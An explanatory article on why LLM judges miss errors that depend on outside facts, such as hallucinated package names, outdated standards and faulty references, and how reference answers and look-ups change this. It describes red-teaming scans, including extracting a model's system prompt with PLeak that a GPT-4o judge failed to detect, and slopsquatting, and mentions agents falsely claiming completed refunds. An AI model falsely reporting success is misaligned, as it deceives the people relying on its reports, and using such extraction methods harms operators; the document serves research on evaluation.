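# Why LLM judges fail on claims that need outside information

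## What an LLM judge reads, and a case where that was not enough

An LLM judge is a language model that grades the output of another model. Companies and researchers use these judges because models produce far more text than people could read, and a judge can apply the same written criteria to all of it quickly and cheaply. A typical judge works only from the text that its operator puts in the prompt. It doesn't open web pages, run code or query databases. The text in the prompt is enough for many questions, but some verdicts depend on facts it doesn't contain.

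*LLM as a Judge* (Burton, Shala and Das, August 2025) describes a small test that shows the problem. The three developers, who worked at the security company Trend Micro, were scanning language models for security weaknesses. They sent a target model a prompt designed to draw out something harmful, then passed the reply to a second model, the judge, whose instructions described what a successful attack looks like. The judge returned a short reason and a verdict of true or false.

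One scan was designed to make deepseek-r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, recommend software that does not exist. The model produced the command `pip install mlj`, which tells Python's installer to fetch a package called mlj from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. A real tool of that name exists, but the project's own page, JuliaAI's *MLJ*, describes it as a machine-learning toolbox for Julia, a different programming language with its own package index. deepseek-r1 had therefore matched the purpose of the software but not the language. Burton and colleagues gave GPT-4 the reply and a description of hallucinated packages and asked whether the reply contained one, but GPT-4 did not recognise it.

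Nothing in the reply looks wrong, because the command has the correct form and the description fits a real tool. Burton and colleagues attribute the miss to training data, which may be months old when a model is released and may include little about some programming languages. The model then fills the gaps with plausible names. The judge has the same weakness as the model it grades. For this task, they stopped asking the judge whether a package existed and looked the name up in the package index instead.

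### From text to verdict

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic arrangement as a function:

verdict = J(x, C)

Here x is the response the judge has to grade, which may be an answer, a piece of code, or the record of an agent's work. C is the supplied context, everything else in the judge's prompt, such as instructions and scoring criteria. J is the judge model. In the mlj test, x was the reply from deepseek-r1 and C was the instructions that described a hallucinated package. Outside information is any fact that a correct verdict depends on but that appears in neither x nor C. In this setup, such a fact can affect the verdict only if the judge happens to recall it from training.

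Judges mostly work in one of two formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge grades a single response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt that has the judge write out its reasoning, then rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Trend Micro's true-or-false verdict is also a pointwise grade. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one. The result is relative, so one response can win even if both recommend packages that do not exist.

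The sample prompt also combines different tasks into one score. A judge can assess clarity from the text alone, but accuracy often depends on information outside it, and a single score doesn't show whether the judge knew the relevant fact or guessed.

One remedy is to add a reference answer to C, so that the judge can compare the response with an answer known to be correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends this for factual tasks where the judge may lack reliable knowledge. Another is to give the judge tools, so that it can search, run code or query a system before deciding. Researchers often call a tool-using judge an "Agent-as-a-Judge", although You and colleagues also apply the label to groups of models that check one another's reasoning without consulting outside information.

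### What a model remembers, and what a registry lists

A model's parametric knowledge is what it retains from training, stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge stops at the training cutoff, the date of the newest material in the training data. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that a model writing code chooses packages from this knowledge without consulting verified package data. A judge without tools relies on the same kind of knowledge to decide whether the chosen package exists.

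The answer is in the package registry, the public index from which a language's installer fetches packages, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A package hallucination is a model's recommendation or import of a package that does not exist in the relevant registry. A name that is made up in one language can be real in another. Spracklen and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 76,489 distinct Python package names that models had invented and found that 6,705 of them, or 8.7%, were real JavaScript packages. They checked the names against nine other registries but not Julia's, so their count would have missed a case like mlj.

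A real name can also be missing from the registry. The modules in Python's standard library, such as `os` and `json`, come with Python, and no registry lists them. Djire and colleagues found that earlier evaluation methods had counted these modules as hallucinations, which inflated the measured hallucination rate for Python by as much as 9.4 percentage points.

Package hallucination remains fairly common in recent models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on almost 40,000 programming prompts each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist.

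Registry state means which packages a registry lists at a given moment, with their owners, dates and versions. It changes constantly. PyPI (2025) reported more than 130,000 new projects that year, and more than 2,000 malware reports for its staff to process. Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can therefore register a name that models tend to invent and publish malicious code under it, which is known as slopsquatting. This seems to happen to few names, since Churilov found that someone had registered about 1% of the hallucinated names within six months. But the correct verdict on a package still depends on the date. If a model invents a name in April and somebody registers it by November, a judge that reads the same response in November would be wrong to say that the package does not exist. Churilov therefore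 counts a name as hallucinated if it was missing from the registry when the model produced it.

### What it takes to settle a claim

An LLM judge can check some claims from the text alone. One example is whether a piece of code opens a reverse shell, a program that connects from the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The connection and the hand-over of the command line are both visible in the code, so a judge that understands programming needs no outside facts. Burton and colleagues used reverse shells as one example of malicious code, and in their experience judges do well on classification tasks like this, where the prompt contains all the necessary information.

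Other claims depend on stable common knowledge. A modest example is the claim that MLJ is Julia software. Work on MLJ began in earnest in December 2018, and JuliaLang's *Beyond ML pipelines with MLJ* (2019) described it as a toolbox in "pure Julia" years before Trend Micro's test, so GPT-4's training data may well have included that fact. A judge can settle such a claim from memory if its training covered the subject well enough and the fact has not changed since.

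Other claims can be settled only by checking the current state of something outside the text, such as whether PyPI lists a package called mlj. Remembering MLJ as Julia software would have given a judge good reason to doubt that it does, but would not have settled the question, because a Python developer could publish an unrelated package under the same name. The same applies when an AI customer service agent reports that it has issued a refund. Its message may be polite, detailed and consistent with the rest of the conversation, but the refund exists only if it is in the shop's database. If it isn't there, the message is a false success, meaning that the agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows that it did not.

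The problem also arises with documents, since later laws, contracts and technical standards replace earlier ones. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, built a test from 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. Some test items pair the same answer, which cites an old standard, with questions that give different dates. The answer is correct for a date before the replacement and wrong for a date after it.

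Where a claim falls also depends on what the operator puts in the prompt. If a judge receives a current and complete record, it can answer a question about the outside world by reading that record. Shah and colleagues gave four recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B, a correct line from the record of replacements, and the models caught nearly every outdated citation. But a faulty record can mislead the judge. When Shah and colleagues deleted 24 of the replacements, so that the record listed those old standards as still in force, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 1 of the 24 bad citations. It had caught 23 of the same 24 when it saw no record, only the titles, dates and summaries of the two standards. The other three models also caught fewer with the faulty record than with no record. So judges newer than GPT-4 still depend heavily on what their operators supply.

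### The leaked system prompt

Trend Micro's second case concerns a system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, which users normally do not see. System prompts can contain passwords, internal rules or details of how a service works, so attackers try to extract them. Burton and colleagues used PLeak, an algorithm that constructs strings of text for this purpose, to get a Llama 3.1 8B model to reveal its system prompt. They then asked GPT-4o to judge whether the attack had worked, and it did not detect the leak.

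Burton and colleagues then added the original system prompt to the judge's instructions and told the judge to compare the response with it. This time the judge detected the leak in the same response. They note that a simple search for matching text would not have been enough, because a model can reveal its instructions in different words. The judge could evidently compare the meaning of two passages once it had both.

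Burton and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4o failed because it lacked the original text. They are probably right, but the instructions also changed between the two attempts. GPT-4o had the judge instructions they had written for detecting malicious code in the failed attempt, and new instructions as well as the original text in the successful one. Some of the improvement may have come from telling the judge what to look for. They do not report a run with instructions about leaks but without the original, which would have separated the two effects.

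There is reason to believe their explanation even without the experiment. A model under attack can make up a system prompt as easily as it can reveal the real one, and the two would look alike to a judge. Better instructions might lead the judge to suspect a leak, but it would need the original prompt to confirm one.

### How much weight the test can bear

Each of Trend Micro's two cases is a single illustrated example. Burton and colleagues mention several other Python and Go packages that their judge missed, but they do not say how many packages it examined, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. The judge was also old. Trend Micro's *Managed Detection and Response* page dates the report to 4 August 2025, more than two years after OpenAI released GPT-4. Trend Micro has a commercial interest too, since the report promotes its products for securing AI systems.

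In a larger comparison, Burton and colleagues assembled more than 800 attacks and responses, had people label each attack as successful or not, and measured how well various models reproduced the labels. Most models performed about equally well. The team preferred Trend Micro's own Primus-Labor-70B for its combination of accuracy and low cost. The published scores pool all attack types, so they do not show how well the judges did on packages, although Burton and colleagues remark that models often struggle with hallucination while handling code evaluation well.

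Scores of this kind rest on a few standard measures. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the judge flags. Suppose a judge examines 1,000 package names, of which 50 are hallucinated. It flags 60 names, and 45 of those are hallucinated. Its precision is 45/60, or 75%, and its recall is 45/50, or 90%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

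F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is about 0.82. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can mislead when bad cases are rare. A judge that flagged nothing would be correct on 950 of the 1,000 names, an accuracy of 95%, but would find no hallucinations.

Some detectors return a score instead of a yes or no. For these, researchers often report AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

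Spracklen and colleagues supply some of the missing error rate. They took real and invented package names from model output and asked four models, "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the judge in the mlj test, reached 0.91 in both precision and recall on names from other models' code, and 0.89 on names from its own. CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, did much worse on other models' names, with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.66, because it tended to label most packages valid. GPT-4 Turbo's memory of PyPI was evidently quite good, so the miss on mlj should not be taken as typical of package names in general. The question was easier than Trend Micro's, though, because the model did not have to pick the name out of a longer reply.

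Even so, a judge that scores 0.91 can give more false warnings than correct ones when few names are invented. Suppose the score means that it misjudges about 9% of real names and 9% of invented ones. Among 1,000 names with 50 hallucinations, roughly the proportion Churilov measured in recent models, the judge would catch about 45 of the invented names. It would also flag about 85 of the 950 real ones, so nearly two-thirds of its warnings would be false.

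## Why the text alone cannot settle some claims

A better judge than GPT-4 Turbo would make fewer mistakes about package names, but even the best judge would make some, because everything it reads and remembers can be consistent with either answer.

### One text, two states of the world

The reply that recommended `pip install mlj` would read the same whether PyPI lists no package called mlj or a Python developer uploaded one last week. The judge's instructions would also be the same, and so would what it learned in training, which ended months earlier. A judge with only this material has no basis for giving different verdicts in the two cases, so either answer, "exists" or "does not exist", would be wrong in one of them.

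Answering at random does not help. A judge that answers "exists" 70% of the time is right 70% of the time if the package exists and 30% of the time if it does not. These two rates add up to 100% however often the judge answers "exists".

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a small version of this for trigram models, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of..." and the same sentence beginning with "He". It sees only "out of" each time, so it cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" is correct. If the two sentences are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong. Reading the whole sentence solves this problem, but reading more of the response does not help a judge when the missing information is in a registry or a database.

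In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a user who asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. An LLM judge that saw only this reply found no error in three separate runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a price range per square foot. The same reply would have been correct if the passages had contained no prices.

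They also state the general condition. Suppose the same output is acceptable in one world but not in another, where a world covers everything the output was supposed to respect. A judge can be right in both worlds only if something it receives differs between them.

### The best score a judge can reach

Most claims are not an even bet. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, given the text and everything the judge remembers. A verdict of "true" is then right with probability p, and a verdict of "false" with probability 1 − p. The judge does best by choosing the more probable answer, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). Statisticians call this the maximum a posteriori rule, and Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use it as the best way to combine the answers of several models. Averaging over all the claims gives the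 bound:

best expected accuracy = average of max(p, 1 − p)

It reaches 100% only if every p is 0 or 1.

Suppose a judge has to say which of 1,000 package names exist. The information it has is enough to settle 700 of them, but leaves some doubt about the other 300.

| Number of names | Chance that each exists | Best verdict | Expected correct | Expected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1 | exists | 700 | 0 |
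| 200 | 0.9 | exists | 180 | 20 invented names missed |
| 100 | 0.4 | does not exist | 60 | 40 real names flagged |

The best judge without a look-up classifies 940 of the 1,000 names correctly, or 94%. It catches 60 of the 80 invented names, a recall of 75%, but also flags 40 real ones, so its precision is 60%. A judge that always answered "exists" would score 92% and catch no invented names. A judge may score slightly above 94% on a single batch by luck, but without a look-up, no judge can average more than 94%.

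An operator who worries more about missing invented names than about false warnings can tell the judge to flag the 200 fairly safe names as well. The judge would catch all 80 invented names, but it would also flag 220 real ones, and its accuracy would fall to 78%. Each of those 200 names is nine times as likely to be real as invented, so the change is worthwhile only if missing an invented name is more than nine times as bad as a false warning. The operator can choose which kind of mistake to accept, but cannot avoid both without more information.

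A look-up supplies that information and settles all 1,000 names if the record is complete and current. A registry is a good record of its own contents, but records compiled from other documents are often worse. In the test by Shah and colleagues, a plain look-up in the record that lacked 24 replacements would have missed all 24 outdated citations.

Their test also shows that real judges can fall well short of the best possible accuracy. Extra information never lowers that limit, because an ideal judge gives a doubtful record only the weight it deserves. Yet the faulty record made all four models miss more, even when the added line was only a true statement that no replacement was recorded. Warning the models that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, but few for Gemma 4 26B.

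### Longer reasoning, repeated votes and panels

The bound depends on what information the judge has, so thinking for longer does not raise it. The judge produces its chain of reasoning from the prompt and its memory, and processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. A model's reasoning usually also involves some randomness, but this comes from a random number generator that has no connection with PyPI. Kumar and colleagues use the same inequality to argue that a judge cannot recover a distinction missing from its input, however capable it is, although they allow that the judge's general knowledge is a second, unreliable source.

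Reasoning helps a judge that has not yet made full use of its information. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. The word contains the answer, so the bound was 100%, and DeepSeek-V3 was far below it. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nobody can work out a birthday by reasoning about a name. For package names, reasoning might help a judge remember that MLJ is Julia software, but the judge would then have no further information to use.

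Repeated voting has a similar effect. Suppose a judge in the invented example answers in proportion to its beliefs, so that for the 100 doubtful names it answers "exists" 40% of the time, whether or not the name is real. It classifies 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of these names correctly. For the 200 names with p = 0.9, the same calculation gives 82%. Its overall accuracy is 91.6%, slightly worse than always answering "exists". If the operator asks many times about each name and takes the majority verdict, the result is the more probable answer for every name, and accuracy rises to 94%, the most that voting can achieve.

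Asking a model the same question twice can also reveal that it is guessing, but doesn't supply the facts it lacks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then compared its two answers and withheld its reply if they disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% of the questions to 9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%.

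One model on a panel may have stored a fact that the others lack. For a panel, p must therefore account for the facts stored in all its members, so the bound can be higher than for any single member. But if no member has any information about a package, nine votes on it provide no more information than one.

Even where the members have the information they need, their votes overlap heavily. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. To measure the overlap, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

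effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

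The sentence pairs in Kohli's test contained everything needed to answer, so the judges' shared errors were errors of reading and reasoning. Their errors probably overlap even more on facts that none of them has seen, but Kohli did not test this.

Turkmen and colleagues calculate what happens as a panel grows without limit. They assume that every model has the same accuracy α, that true and false statements are equally common, and that a hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the question, affects all the models alike. If ρ is the strength of this shared influence, the error rate never falls below

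Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) ÷ √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time, with ρ = 0.5, the floor is about 12%. It disappears only when the models' errors are independent.

### Two kinds of missing fact

You et al. describe two ways in which a judge can lack the information it needs. In the first, the deciding evidence is part of the state of some system, and the text does not record it. Their examples include database records, files in a workspace, the output of a piece of code, and live web pages. In the second, the judge needs a fact about the world that is in neither its prompt nor the knowledge stored in its parameters, such as whether a stated dose matches current prescribing information or whether a scientific paper supports the claim that cites it. The judge then has to rely on its prior beliefs, and may mark down a new but valid approach because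 it is unfamiliar.

You and colleagues treat both as the same "closed-world limit". In the bound, both leave p somewhere between 0 and 1, but they differ in how much more training could help. A judge might learn the recommended dose of a drug from more training, if the recommendation is old enough to be in the training data. It will not learn that way whether an agent entered a particular refund in a shop's private database this morning. At best, it may have learned how often such claims by agents are false.

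### What learning theory adds

Two theoretical papers address related questions. Neither is about LLM judges as such, so applying them to judges is an inference.

Kalai and colleagues set out to explain why models produce falsehoods, and their argument runs through a task much like a judge's. In their "Is-It-Valid" problem, a classifier receives a statement that is equally likely to be valid or a random error, and has to say which. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They prove that

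rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × Is-It-Valid error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: how far the model and its training data differ in the share of text above the threshold. If both terms are close to zero, a model that misclassifies 10% of statements must generate errors at least about 20% of the time.

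A second theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, its error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, so the number seen once can be used to estimate how much the data left out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The theorem doesn't imply that the model forgets the facts it saw once. Its exact form subtracts several correction terms, so with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% in the birthday case.

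These results assume that the training data contain no errors and that the facts in the second theorem are random and independent of one another. The error rates are unavoidable only for a calibrated model straight out of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can avoid errors by saying "I don't know", and that later training can encourage this. A judge that may decline to give a verdict can avoid errors in the same way, but the claim then stays unsettled. The theorems also assume that the prompt and response alone determine whether the response is valid. Kalai and colleagues list cases that depend on hidden context as a limitation, so the theorems do not cover a package whose existence depends on the date.

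The first theorem shows that a model which cannot recognise valid statements will generate errors, but a model may still recognise errors that it would make itself. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, recognised most of the invented package names in its own output when Spracklen and colleagues asked about them. The second theorem applies more directly to judges. If a judge never saw a fact in training and cannot derive it from a pattern, it can only go by how often such claims tend to be true. Package names follow patterns, so a judge may do better on them than on birthdays.

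In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a program can learn to tell if a model ever hallucinates. They describe each possible world as a set of true statements. The program has a list of candidate worlds but does not know which is real. It sees the true statements one after another, in an order chosen by an adversary, and can check whether any given statement belongs to a candidate world or to the model's output. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always correctly judges whether everything the model produces is true.

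They prove this is possible exactly when the detector could also work out which world is the real one. Results from the 1960s to 1980s show that working this out is impossible for most infinite collections of candidate worlds. For example, suppose a model produces every statement in some infinite list, and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. However many true statements the detector has seen, one it has not seen may be the false one. If it judges statement 17 false because that statement has been missing for a long time, the adversary can present statement 17 and hold back another, so the detector may have to keep revising its verdict forever.

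Giving the detector false statements labeled as false solves the problem. If the detector eventually receives every statement, marked true or false, it only has to check whether the model produces any marked false. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection of worlds.

Their impossibility result allows the detector unlimited computing power and error-free data, so neither faster hardware nor cleaner data would overturn it. But it concerns a whole model, without prompts, and does not predict how often a judge will be wrong about one claim. It also does not apply to a fixed package registry, because a registry is a finite list. A detector that always guessed that the registry contains exactly the names it has seen so far would be right once it had seen them all, although it would have no way to confirm that it had. Similarly, a judge's failure to remember a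 package is only weak evidence that the package does not exist. A complete registry provides the missing negative information, since any name it does not list is not a registered package.

### Larger models and newer facts

Larger models generally know more, which raises the bound. Suppose a model with a better memory can separate the 200 fairly safe names in the hypothetical example into the 180 real ones and the 20 invented ones. Its p for each is now 0 or 1, and the best possible accuracy rises from 94% to 96%. Suppose also that developers may have registered the 100 doubtful names after the model's training cutoff. A larger model with the same cutoff would not help with these, because its training data would not include the registrations either. The judge can still consider whether a name sounds plausible, but models tend to invent plausible names.

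A newer model with a later cutoff may correctly identify which of the 100 exist, but developers will have registered others by the time it is in use. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which summarizes research by Kalai and colleagues, argues more broadly that some real questions have no available answer, regardless of a model's size or how well it searches or reasons.

Kumar and colleagues compared the value of a stronger judge with that of better information. They had three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, check claims with and without the source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The worst judge with the documents scored 0.775, compared with 0.587 for the best judge without them, even though the most expensive judge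 cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

The comparison probably understates how well a judge with a good memory can do, because the correct verdict depended on whether the document supported the claim, and a claim can be true without that support. Kumar and colleagues also warn that the similar scores of the three judges without documents, all between 0.565 and 0.587, do not rule out a better judge scoring higher.

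## Judging from memory and from a supplied answer

A judge that cannot look anything up usually still gives a verdict, by comparing the claim with its parametric knowledge. This works well for subjects that its training data covered often. But a claim that matches nothing in that knowledge may be invented, or it may be true but too rare or too new for the judge to have learned it. A judge that tends to accept unfamiliar claims will miss the invented ones, while one that tends to reject them will mark true statements as false.

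### Missed inventions and false alarms

Scientific references show both errors clearly, because public databases hold the correct records. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked twelve language models to pick out faulty references from memory. The genuine references were mostly to machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023. The faulty ones included references to papers that do not exist and references that gave the wrong details for real papers.

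Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 5% of the genuine references but caught just 48% of the faulty ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the faulty ones but flagged 70% of the genuine ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance, each catching more than 90% of the faulty references and flagging about 15% of the genuine ones. If 2% of references are faulty, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference papers, only about one in ten of Sonnet 4.6's warnings would be correct.

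How a model treats unfamiliar references depends partly on the prompt. In a smaller test with four models and 150 references, rewording the prompt changed a model's false alarm rate (the share of genuine references it flagged) by 10 to 37 percentage points, but hardly changed how the models ranked. An operator can therefore use such results to choose a model, but not to predict its false alarm rate with a different prompt.

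The models' memory was weakest on exact details. Most of them caught nearly every reference that named a nonexistent venue. They did much worse when a reference gave a real paper the wrong authors, taken from another paper, or got a word or two of its title wrong. To notice these errors, a judge has to remember the details of that particular paper, which may appear only a few times in its training data.

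Familiar material can also make a false claim look true. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Llama 3.1 70B accepted a claim about diatomaceous earth, a powder some people take as a supplement, because it associated the powder with mineral absorption. The claim also covered detoxification, for which there is little evidence. *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking on Chinese misinformation, reports a similar pattern. Its researchers inspected 500 flawed explanations from each model for plausible-sounding false claims, and in more than 60% of them the model had taken the misinformation as fact. That figure covers only explanations already known to be flawed, so it does not show how often models make this mistake.

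### Recent facts marked as false

A model's knowledge also goes out of date, and the model may not signal this. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimate when a model's training data ends by testing the model on recent events. They warn that a model can mix outdated facts with general knowledge as it reasons. *CANDY* gives the example of a model that described COVID-19 vaccination as an ongoing worldwide effort without mentioning its training cutoff. The model had relied on what it saw often in training instead of the date the user gave.

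A judge that relies on memory can mark a true statement as false. Kim and colleagues measured this with 300 genuine references to papers from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of them, compared with 41.1% of the older ones. Eight of the twelve models flagged between 59.5% and 88.7%. These models mostly treated unfamiliar papers as nonexistent.

Two of the newest models did much better. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.3% of the recent papers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12.0%, almost the same as their rates for older papers in the same round of tests. (Both flagged more of the older papers when Kim and colleagues retested them four months later, which suggests that the hosted models or their settings had changed.) The two models may have seen the recent papers in training, since their cutoffs were among the latest, or they may be better at recognising that an unfamiliar paper can be real. Kim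 and colleagues checked whether Opus 4.7 could name a paper's authors from its title, and they regard the results as preliminary evidence for the second explanation.

Reminding a model of its training cutoff also reduced the false alarms on recent papers, mainly because the model declined to give a verdict more often. Somebody still had to check those papers.

LLM judges show a similar decline on news and rumours. Yang and colleagues had seven models judge claims from before 2024 and claims from 2025 without web search, and allowed them to answer "unknown". GPT-4o's F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) fell from 70.1 on the older claims to 48.7 on the newer ones. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth fell from 0.41 to about zero, which is no better than guessing. It answered "unknown" to 29% of the newer claims, up from 7.5% of the older ones, but this was not enough to make up for what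 it did not know. The F1 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the newer models in the test, fell less, from 72.9 to 64.4.

All seven models did worse on the newer claims. But the scores combine both kinds of error, and the newer claims may have been harder for other reasons, such as their topics. The test with scientific references is better evidence that judges reject true things because they are new.

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) collected such mistakes in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They took true claims from Wikipedia's pages on current events in 2024 and 2025, and kept the 3,995 that models judged wrongly from memory. The number does not give an error rate, because they discarded the claims that models got right, but it does show that such mistakes are easy to find.

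### Giving the judge the answer

When the prompt includes a reference answer, the judge only has to compare two texts. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this helps.

Krumdick and colleagues collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions. Forty of the questions covered maths and reasoning and came from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models. Experts wrote the other 160, on business and finance, and the answers to them. Three analysts graded each response as correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped the responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict and used the rest to test five LLM judges. Each judge graded the responses with no reference answer, with an answer it had written itself, and with an answer written or corrected by a person.

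They measured agreement between judge and analysts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = 1 − (1 − pₒ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts on which the two sides agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of verdicts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

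The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so Krumdick and colleagues could compare the questions each judge got right with those it got wrong. These are the results for GPT-4o when it graded one response at a time:

| Reference answer | Kappa on questions GPT-4o got right | Kappa on questions GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.52 | 0.24 |
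| Human-written answer | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Without help, GPT-4o graded poorly on questions it could not answer. Seeing its own answers barely helped, since they were wrong. Seeing human-written answers raised agreement from 0.21 to 0.67, far more than the margin of error of about 0.12 on each figure. The other four judges also improved on the questions they had got wrong, with Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, going from 0.07 to 0.57.

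An average over all questions can hide how much less reliable a judge is on the ones it cannot answer. GPT-4o's overall kappa without a reference was 0.48, close to its kappa on the questions it could answer, because it answered most questions correctly.

Two features of the test affect how far the result applies. The analysts could also see the human-written answers, so some of the improvement may come from the judge and analysts using the same text. Many of the questions were calculations that a good enough judge could solve from the text, so the upper limit on accuracy without a reference was higher than it would be for a claim about a database. The low scores reflect poor reasoning as well as missing facts. A reference answer makes up for both, but the test does not show how much each contributed.

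### Faulty reference answers

A reference answer helps only if it is right. GPT-4 wrote the MT-Bench references for the maths and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they used were wrong or inconsistent. One question asked for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). Because of a sign error, the reference gave the area as 0 instead of 3. A judge that followed this reference would have marked every correct response as wrong.

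Krumdick and colleagues also wrote deliberately faulty references, which kept the style of the human-written answers but changed a fact or a step so that the result was wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with the human-written references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the faulty ones. With references taken from unrelated questions, it was 0.50. A slightly wrong reference can therefore harm judging more than an obviously irrelevant one.

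People do not have to write every reference. When the references were GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct, kappa on the same questions was 0.61, and the difference from 0.69 was not statistically significant. Checking a model's answer is often less work than writing one, but this only helps with questions that some model can answer.

Good references can also make up for a weaker judge, at least partly. When grading single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, scored 0.63 with human-written reference answers, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with its own answers as references. In pairwise comparison, GPT-4o scored higher, with 0.64 against 0.56 for Qwen. Qwen with human-written answers beat GPT-4o without any reference in both formats.

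The judge still matters when the reference is good. Krumdick and colleagues tried simpler programs that picked whichever of two responses was more similar to the human-written answer. The best program reached a kappa of 0.38, compared with 0.50 for the worst LLM judge and 0.87 for the best. Similarity measures often miss correct responses that use different words or a different method from the reference.

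### When the reference contradicts the judge's memory

A judge may also fail to use the answer it receives. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing the true reference answers to questions from four public datasets with false ones. For a question asking who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced the true answer, Shere Khan, with Bing Russell, a name from an unrelated question. They then produced two responses, one giving each answer, and had thirteen judges grade both responses against each reference. They counted a verdict as right if the judge accepted a response that matched the reference in its prompt or rejected one that did not.

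Under this rule, a judge that receives the false reference should accept Bing Russell, because the operator has asked whether the response matches the reference, not whether it is true. The false references stand in for true ones that contradict a judge's memory, such as the name of a president elected after its training cutoff. By making up the references, Lee and colleagues could create as many of these conflicts as they needed and know the right verdict in each case.

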